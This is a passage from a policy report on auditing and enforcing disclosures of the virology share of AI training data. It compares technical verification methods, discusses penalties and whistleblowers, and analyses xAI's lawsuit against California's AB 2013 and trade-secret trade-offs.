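3. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, called checkpoints. It later gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
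4. The auditor checks that the seed matches the data, that the starting parameters match the seed, and that the last checkpoint is the finished model.
5. For each segment of training between two checkpoints, the auditor takes about 1% of the data and measures how well the model predicted it before and after.
6. The auditor looks for segments in which the parameters moved unusually far or the loss on unseen text jumped.
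7. The auditor repeats the training for suspicious segments and a few random ones, then compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

The fifth step works because a model briefly memorises the text it has just trained on. Its predictions for a text improve most at the checkpoint right after it trained on that text, and the improvement then fades. If the developer lists novels it did not train the model on, this improvement will be missing.

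Apart from the repeated training, the checks would cost about 1.3% as much as the original run, or roughly $3,500 for B and $1.7 million for D at the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed. The main experiment had 18 training segments, so repeating one would add another 5.6%, or about $15,000 for a run the size of B's.

Choi and colleagues tried to fool their method, mostly using a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They also confirmed the memorisation effect in models with up to 1 billion parameters. The method detected a false record made by joining two training runs, because the parameters changed abruptly at the join and the model had not memorised the earlier data. It also detected invented checkpoints, because they lacked the usual pattern of memorisation. Finally, it detected when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used in a segment, so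 it would detect B's imaginary novels.

Hidden extra data is harder to detect, because the auditor cannot test the model's memory of undisclosed text. The researchers added 5% undisclosed computer code to one segment. The parameters moved further than usual, and repeating the segment confirmed that something was wrong. But the researchers concede that the method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

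B's developer could probably exploit this weakness. If B's training had 100 segments, each would cover about 80 billion tokens. Hiding all 76 billion tokens of virology in one segment would nearly double its length, which an auditor would notice. Spreading them evenly would add only about 1% to each segment, and nobody has tested whether repeating a segment would reveal so small an addition. The developer could also skip the same amount of listed text to keep the parameters from moving too far.

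The method does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the training data does not exist in advance. The auditor needs access to the developer's data and parameters, and hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. Choi and colleagues present their checks as a starting point and do not claim to have proved them secure.

### Proving a proportion without showing the data

In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023), Duddu, Das and colleagues looked for ways to prove what proportion of a model's training data has a given property while keeping the data private. They call this "property attestation". In one version, the auditor trains about a thousand small models on data with known proportions, then trains a classifier to predict the proportion from a model's parameters.

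One test of this method used census records, with the share of women varying in steps of 10 percentage points. When set to accept 5% of false claims, the classifier accepted every true claim that the data included no women, but only 13% of true claims that half the people were women, even with a margin of 10 points either way. Telling a share of 0.05% from one of 1% would be far harder. Training a thousand models like B would also cost about $270 million.

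Another version uses cryptography to split the data into two parts that each look random, and sends them to servers run by separate companies. The servers work together to calculate the proportion and train the model, without either company seeing the data. This always gives the right answer, and calculating the proportion takes few resources. But training models with only a few small layers took 18 to 35 minutes and generated up to 1.4 terabytes of traffic.

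The researchers suggest starting with the less demanding test and using the exact one for appeals or random checks. A regulator could do the same with other methods, for example by sampling every flagged developer's data and asking for full training records only if the sample or a tip raised doubts.

### Secure hardware

Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the computer cannot read or change. The chip can sign a statement giving the fingerprints of the program that ran there, the data that went in and the result that came out. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built such a system for language models in *PAL*M*, using an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI.

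For B, one signed statement could show that a sorting program had processed a certain dataset and found a virology share of 1%. Another could show that training on the same dataset had produced a certain model. The regulator would check that this model's fingerprint matched that of the model the company released. If the developer had left 76 billion tokens out of the dataset, the fingerprints would not match. The regulator would learn the share and confirm that nothing was missing without seeing the data or the parameters, though errors in the sorting program could still make the share inaccurate.

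The added time can be small. Training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 this way added 24 minutes to a run of nearly seven hours when the data stayed on disk. Fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took about 1.4% longer. Calculating how an attribute was distributed across a large collection of novels took 9.6 hours instead of 5.5. When the data fitted in the protected memory, all three tasks took almost no extra time.

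These comparisons leave out the overhead of running the chips in secure mode. *Atlas* (2025), which describes a system for tracking how developers build models, cites a study that found an overhead of less than 10% for fine-tuning models such as Llama 2 on secure Intel processors. However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that the overhead can be substantial when training on large amounts of data, because the machine has to encrypt what goes in and out.

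Scale is a bigger obstacle. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a single H100 and left training across many machines to future work. At the rated speed of the older A100, one chip would take six or seven weeks to train C and about 40 years to train A or B. A single-chip system could therefore realistically cover the full training of only one of the four models, C.

Training inside a secure area can also be too slow in older data centres. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), most secure areas available today are on ordinary processors, which often can't train a large model fast enough. The paper proposes keeping the model and the checks in the secure area while unprotected AI chips do most of the arithmetic. The secure area would then recalculate a random part of the chips' work. The paper is about privacy, but a regulator could use the same arrangement to check training data.

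A regulator must also consider who owns the machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues do not try to defend against physical tampering or attacks that extract secrets from clues such as timing. A developer with its own data centre would have plenty of opportunity for both. Training on an independent cloud provider's machines would reduce this risk.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a calculation was correct without revealing the private information used in it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that training on a certain dataset produced its model and that 1% of the dataset was virology, without the regulator having to trust any chip.

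Proving a whole training run takes far too long. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. The GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues used had 18,000 steps. Even if each step took no longer than Kaizen's, proving that run would take six months, and its model has only about 1/65 of B's parameters.

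Newer systems avoid this by proving less. *ZKPROV* (2025), for example, describes a way to link a model to an authorised dataset without proving every training step. This could help a hospital show that its model was trained on approved records. A regulator looking for hidden virology data needs instead to rule out training data that the developer didn't report.

Liang and colleagues leave the training data out of the proof. The developer commits to a fixed set of parameters, and only then does the auditor choose a text, for which the developer proves how well the committed model predicts it. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof for a 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They made these estimates by timing the main parts of the calculation separately and adding up the times.

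This could still help expose a false report. In published work that Liang and colleagues cite, extra training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. If B's developer reported a share of 0.05% but proved an unusually low loss on virology papers for a model of B's size, the regulator would have a reason to ask for the training records. The result would not prove the report false, because better training methods might have helped B learn more from the same amount of text.

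### Auditors, penalties and whistleblowers

Most of these methods need the developer's cooperation, so they depend on a regulator with the power and staff to demand it. Shen and colleagues use American food labels to show what happens when enforcement is weak. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency and the Department of Agriculture both later stopped checking labels by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. These agencies employ many scientists and can buy the products in any shop, whereas an AI regulator usually has few experts and cannot buy a developer's training data.

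If the regulator had a right to see the data, random audits would be affordable, since checking 1,000 passages takes an expert a few days at most. The regulator should choose the auditor, because an auditor that depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient.

Penalties also have to be large enough to deter false reports when few developers get caught. Shen and colleagues report that California's Unfair Competition Law, the likely route for enforcing Assembly Bill 2013, allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court treated one false statement as one violation, the penalty would be under 1% of B's computing bill. The EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million, and even a 1 in 100 chance of a €15 million fine is an expected loss of €150,000.

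Private lawsuits are unlikely to fill the enforcement gap in California. People who sue under the Unfair Competition Law must show that the faulty disclosure cost them money, and they cannot collect civil penalties. Full disclosure can also invite copyright or privacy lawsuits, so a developer may decide that breaking the disclosure law is less risky than complying. Shen and colleagues recommend naming one agency to enforce the rules, giving it enough resources, and setting proportionate penalties.

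Penalizing only under-reporting could encourage over-reporting. After the United States required labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be punished for over-reporting than for under-reporting. Developers might likewise report a virology share well above their best estimate to be safe, which would make B hard to distinguish from the false alarms. Requiring a range and the sampling results, as the eight-line form does, would make over-reporting easier to spot.

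Whistleblowers may be the best source on data left out of a report, since the staff who assembled a dataset know what went into it. Their evidence is more useful when the report is precise. An employee who knows that B was trained on 80 billion tokens of virology can see that a reported figure of 4 billion is false, but could not call the report false if it listed only "scientific text". Such an employee can report the false figure through the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

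The AI Office can follow up a tip with a formal request for information, and the AI Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough to judge whether a provider has complied, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. The provision on access does not mention training data, so a provider could dispute a demand for a random sample of it. A law that required providers to report domain shares should give the regulator an explicit right to take such a sample.

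### What each method can confirm today

| Method | What the regulator needs | Can it confirm the share of the listed data? | Can it confirm that nothing is missing? | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The model's predictions | No | No, but it can suggest that the developer used a known collection | 12 billion parameters |
| Tokenizer analysis | The tokenizer | No, its errors are too large for small shares | No | Commercial tokenizers |
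| Random sampling | The training data | Yes | No | Works at any size |
| Proof of training data | Data, code, checkpoints and suitable hardware | Only that the developer used the listed data | No, but it can reveal large additions | 1 billion parameters for memorisation, 124 million for hidden data |
| Attestation from parameters | The model's parameters | Only very coarsely | No | Small classifiers |
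| Secure hardware | Signed statements from the chips | Yes, if the sorting program is accurate | Yes, if nobody tampers with the chips | 8 billion parameters for fine-tuning, 124 million for full training, both on one AI chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | A proof from the developer | In principle | In principle | 10 million parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of loss | A proof from the developer | No | No, but a low loss can raise suspicion | 13 billion parameters, estimated from separate parts |
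| Whistleblowers | An informed employee | Sometimes | No, but they can reveal an omission | Works at any size |

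## What disclosure costs developers and how secrets can be protected

Developers could report how much hazardous data they used without revealing the rest of their data mixture, as long as the exact figures go to a regulator and stay confidential. Publishing exact figures would be riskier, both commercially and legally. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has asked a US appeals court to block California's much vaguer disclosure law, partly because of trade secrets. Developers also have reason to stay silent because copyright holders could use a list of sources to sue them, and someone planning an attack could use a public list of models trained on a high share of hazardous data to choose one.

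### What a rival could copy

A developer cannot calculate the best data mixture in advance, so it typically trains small models on several mixtures and compares the results. If B's developer tested 30 mixtures on models the size of C, it would use 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about $25,000 of computing at the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed. That is 9% of the computing bill for B. If D's developer tested 30 mixtures on models the size of A, it would spend about $8 million. A rival that obtained the winning mixture could skip these tests.

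The rival would still need similar data, and the mixture might not suit its own model. Gu and colleagues found that a model starts to learn a set of facts when they reach a certain share of its training data, and that this share depends on the model's size. A good mixture for D could therefore be a poor one for A.

xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives a detailed version of the commercial argument. The company claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods for cleaning them. Its example is legal data. Many developers would think of collecting text from court websites, but fewer might think of Justia, a legal information site, and a rival that learned about this source could collect the same pages. xAI also says competitors would find its choice of mixture extremely valuable, including how it balances text, images and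 audio.

xAI has an obvious interest in saying so, and secrecy in the industry is already incomplete. Companies that publish their tokenizers give away rough proportions of languages and computer code, as Hayase and colleagues showed, though not the share of a subject as small as virology.

### Copyright claims and public danger

A developer that calls its sources a trade secret may also be worried about lawsuits. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta said it had trained on only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful". A fuller list would presumably help the copyright owners, since each title on it could support a claim.

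A domain share doesn't show which titles were used, so it would be much less useful in court. The number of unique domain tokens could be more revealing. Suppose, with invented figures, that all the openly licensed virology papers came to 10 billion tokens. If B's developer reported 20 billion unique virology tokens, publishers would know that at least half came from somewhere else, and those without a licensing deal might ask whether their papers were used.

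Keeping the report from the public would reduce this risk but not remove it, because a copyright owner could ask a court to order its release. However, as xAI points out, courts have issued protective orders covering AI training data, including one in a 2024 case against OpenAI.

Disclosure can also endanger the public, especially when anyone can download the model. If a regulator announced that B had an unusually high virology share, it would tell people who want to cause harm which model to try. A skilled person could find B anyway by asking a few dozen models some virology questions. The announcement would mainly help people without those skills, who also have the most to gain from a model's help.

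CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the California law, argues the opposite in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). It says that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has removed it. Developers with low shares could publish them without creating a danger. But if the developers of A and D did so, people would begin to wonder why B's developer had not, and could draw conclusions from its silence even if a regulator kept B's figure confidential.

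### How lawmakers balanced secrecy and openness

California's Assembly Bill 2013 began as a consumer measure, according to *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for an April hearing. Nearly every lobbying group for the large technology companies opposed the bill, according to San Jose Inside's *Legislative Battle with AI Industry Shifts to CA Senate*. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that the bill could expose trade secrets, particularly the selection of datasets. SIIA, a software industry association, and other groups called the bill burdensome and unclear, and asked legislators to define terms such as "training" more precisely and to cover only high-risk AI systems.

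The California Assembly passed AB 2013 by 56 votes to 8. The 17 June 2024 version of the bill called for "high-level summaries" of training datasets (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2013 (Irwin)*, 2024), and the final law still uses that vague phrase. However, the industry did not get the narrower scope it wanted.

The European Commission explained its compromise in the notice that accompanies its template for public summaries. It received more than 430 responses to a first consultation and later took comments from 111 stakeholders. It generally required specific details only where someone needs them to exercise a right under EU law.

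This rule explains why the template requires more detail about some sources than others. Providers disclose little about licensed data because the copyright holders who signed the contracts already know about the deals. They disclose more about public datasets because anyone can already see what those contain.

The reasoning works for copyright but not for hazardous data. The publisher that licensed virology papers to B's developer knows about the deal, but the AI Office does not.

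In the notice, the Commission also recommends that providers voluntarily tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular website that is missing from the summary. The copyright holder gets an answer to one narrow question, and the provider keeps the rest of the list private. A regulator could ask developers about virology data in the same way.

### xAI's case against California

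xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it published a short statement about its training data that, it said, revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the state from enforcing the law until the case was over. To get one, xAI had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win.

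xAI made three constitutional arguments. The main one for trade secrets relies on the Fifth Amendment, which says the government may not take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property. xAI argued that a trade secret is valuable only while its owner can keep others from learning it, so a law that forces the owner to publish it destroys the property.

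xAI also argued that it should win under a more flexible test, which considers the owner's expectations, its financial loss and the nature of the government's action. The company had started building its datasets in early 2023, before anyone introduced the bill, and the law covers models released since January 2022. xAI cited *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a 2002 decision in which another federal appeals court sided with tobacco companies that did not want to disclose their ingredients. That court wrote that a state should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it completely destroys valuable trade secrets.

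xAI's second argument was that the law violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI said that California was dictating what it had to say, and that the exemptions for security, aircraft and national defence systems favoured some viewpoints over others. It wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to that interest. It said the law would fail even an easier test, because consumers care about how well a model works and only competitors could use the details of its data.

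Finally, xAI called the law too vague. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and the company said it could not tell whether a "high-level summary" meant 100 words or 100 pages.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction against California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found the trade-secret claim too abstract. A company has to identify its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field. xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies use some of the same datasets, and it had not alleged that its own datasets were unique, much larger or smaller than its competitors', or cleaned in a distinctive way.

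The judge wrote that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" qualify as trade secrets, according to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026). xAI could therefore try again with evidence about its own data.

The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they help people decide whether to use a product. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He found it hard to believe xAI's claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point. He found the vagueness claim weaker, since xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

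### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Its opening brief called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. As Popular AI recounts, xAI later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that the law asks only for general descriptions and that xAI had still not named a specific secret it would have to publish.

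Nearly 30 organisations and scholars signed a brief supporting the state. According to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), they compare the summaries to ingredient labels and say that xAI has already complied without apparent harm. But xAI says it left its trade secrets out of the statement it published, so the lack of apparent harm does not show what would happen if the state demanded more.

The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to block the law temporarily. Bernal has paused the main case in the meantime, so a final answer on trade secrets could take much longer.

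Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a ruling that strict scrutiny applies could threaten nearly any disclosure law, including the laws on advanced AI models in California, New York and Illinois. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness could still bring down AB 2013, but would probably do less damage to other laws. A lawyer at one of the groups supporting California told Transformer that the courts would probably side with the state.

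### What the case means for reporting exact shares

AB 2013 does not require developers to publish percentages, so a win for California would not settle whether a state can do so. The trade-secret argument would be stronger against such a rule. xAI's claim failed at this stage because it was too general, but B's developer could point to a single figure, 1%, produce records of the tests that led to it, and explain how a competitor would use it.

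The state's free speech argument would also be weaker. Bernal accepted AB 2013 as a way to inform customers, but few customers choose a chatbot based on how much virology data it was trained on. California would have to defend the rule as a safety measure, and a court might then decide that the disclosure was not commercial speech. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law requiring social media companies to report on their content moderation, according to an article in Lawfare.

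A more recent case about climate reporting is a little more encouraging for the state. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. A domain share resembles the reports the court allowed because it measures something the company did itself. But deciding which text counts as hazardous involves more judgement than measuring fuel use.

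A confidential report to a regulator would avoid much of this trouble. The secret would keep most of its commercial value, so the developer would find it harder to argue that the government had taken it. Bernal also distinguished between laws that make companies inform the public directly and laws that make them report to the government. Under the precedent he followed, courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that require direct public disclosure, unless the disclosure is commercial speech. A law that requires reports to a regulator might face an easier test, but he did not have to decide that.

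Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points to California's Senate Bill 53 as a model. The bill lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish and requires the government to leave those secrets out of its own public reports. A rule on domain shares could do the same, but developers should not be able to remove the share from the regulator's copy, because the report would be useless without it.

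Sokhansanj explains that whether a disclosure law takes property depends partly on how much confidentiality the owner could reasonably expect when it developed the secret. A new law would therefore be safer if it covered only models whose training starts after it takes effect. It could also avoid most of the vagueness problem by defining each domain and supplying a form.

### How much a few percentages reveal

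Some open projects publish their exact data mixtures, so disclosure does not have to ruin a developer. These projects are weak evidence about companies that sell access to their models, because many open projects want others to copy their work. OpenAI and Anthropic also posted statements under AB 2013 without suing, but the statements are too general to show that either company would accept a duty to publish the percentages in its data mixture.

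A better reply is that a hazard report covers very little of the mixture. A rival that learned B's virology share would still not know how the developer divided the other 99% among code, mathematics, news and everything else. It also would not know where the virology text came from or how the developer cleaned it.

The share of training data from a field could be more sensitive for a company that specialises in it. A high figure could reveal before launch that the company was building a tool for vaccine researchers, and figures for several versions would show whether it was investing more in the subject. The risk also grows with the number of domains reported. A regulator that asked about 30 subjects would learn a large part of the training mixture, so it should ask only about domains that could help someone cause mass harm.

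Other lines on the eight-line form could be worth more to a rival than the share itself. They include the total number of training tokens, how often the developer repeated its data, and how much of the domain text a machine wrote. Hiding the total would not help if the regulator published two of the other figures:

total tokens = domain tokens ÷ domain share

Dividing B's 80 billion domain tokens by their 1% share gives a total of 8 trillion tokens. Disclosing ranges instead of exact figures would hide the total much better. If the regulator disclosed only that B had between 10 and 100 billion domain tokens and a share between 0.5% and 2%, the total could be anything from 500 billion to 20 trillion.

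### Four ways to limit disclosure

A regulator could collect the information in several ways, and the table shows four of them applied to B. The certificate and the trigger both use a limit of 10^21 FLOP of domain compute, and B has 3.8 × 10^21.

| Design | What the public learns about B | What the regulator learns | Who examines the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bands | Virology share of 0.5–2% | The same band | The developer |
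| Confidential report | Nothing | All eight lines of the form | The developer, with possible audits |
| Yes-or-no certificate | Nothing, if the regulator keeps it private | B is over the limit | An independent auditor |
| Report above a trigger | Nothing | All eight lines, because B is over the limit | The developer, with possible audits |

Publishing the bands would let researchers and journalists compare models, which matters if they don't trust the regulator to act. But it would also point potential attackers towards B and C, and make D look as harmless as A because both have the same low share. Bands of domain compute would rank D correctly, but would also show attackers which models had learned the most from hazardous text.

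A confidential report gives the regulator the most information, including the figures it needs to work out what share is normal. Outsiders get nothing, so they cannot tell whether the regulator is ignoring a dangerous model. The regulator could partly fix this by publishing statistics, such as the median share of training data that concerns virology and the number of models it had investigated. Each statistic would have to cover enough developers that none could deduce another's figure. If only two companies reported on a type of model, for example, each could calculate the other's from the published average.

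A yes-or-no certificate is the best way to keep a developer's secrets from the regulator, but an auditor has to see some of the data. The certificate also gives the regulator very little information. It would show that B and D are both over the limit, but not that D's domain compute is 25 times B's. The regulator would have to ask for more details before deciding which to investigate first. A cryptographic certificate could remove the need to trust an auditor, but the methods for producing one are not yet practical for models the size of B.

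Requiring reports only above a trigger reduces the number of confidential files. A's developer would file nothing, although it would still have to measure its data to know that the model was below the trigger. But the regulator could not distinguish A's developer from one that had never measured its data or was hiding a high share. A short declaration from every developer above a low compute level would solve this. It would state only that the model was below the trigger, and the regulator could punish false declarations.

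The best arrangement combines several of these designs. Developers would file a confidential declaration, and those over the limit would file the full form. The regulator would publish statistics about all the models without naming any. B's developer would have to give the regulator eight lines of figures, which its competitors would not see.

### Protecting the regulator's files

A collection of confidential reports would attract competitors and anyone looking for a dangerous model. The regulator can limit the damage from a leak by collecting as little as possible. Someone who stole B's form would get only a few figures, while a stolen copy of its dataset would give them 20 billion tokens of virology text. Auditors should therefore read their samples on the developer's own systems and take away only the counts.

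The regulator could also copy precautions that companies use. xAI says it gives employees access only to the datasets they need, ends that access when a project is over, and runs drills for security breaches. The regulator could restrict each report to the few officials working on it and delete the details once the model was no longer of interest, keeping only what it needed for its statistics. It should store any secret definition of hazardous text separately from the reports, because someone with both would know what to look for and which models had learned it.

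### The burden on small developers

Small developers have less to lose from revealing their mixtures, but they would find it harder to afford the measurement. Mullin (2025) made a similar complaint about another California bill in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He welcomed the delay because the bill "threatened small developers in the name of AI 'transparency'".

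The cost of checking a sample depends mainly on how many flagged passages an expert must read, and hardly at all on the size of the model. The table assumes one minute per passage and an invented rate of $100 an hour. The full check uses a sample of 100,000 passages, and the quick check uses 2,000.

| Model and check | Expert's time | Cost | Compared with the computing bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, full check | 17 hours | $1,700 | 0.001% |
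| B, full check | 32 hours | $3,200 | 1.2% |
| C, full check | 76 hours | $7,600 | 9 times the bill |
| C, quick check | 1.5 hours | $150 | 18% |

A full check would be easy for D's developer but unreasonable to require of C's, so a regulator should accept the quick check from small developers and pay for any further checking itself.

Many small developers use the same public datasets, so a regulator or university could also save them work by measuring the virology share of each popular dataset once and publishing the result. Developers that used a dataset unchanged could report the published figure, but those that filtered it would have to measure again, because an ordinary quality filter can change a subject's share severalfold.

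Developers should measure their data when they train the model, while they still know what is in it. xAI complained that finding and summarising its data gets more expensive the older the model is. A small team that has deleted its files or lost the person who assembled them might not be able to do it at all.
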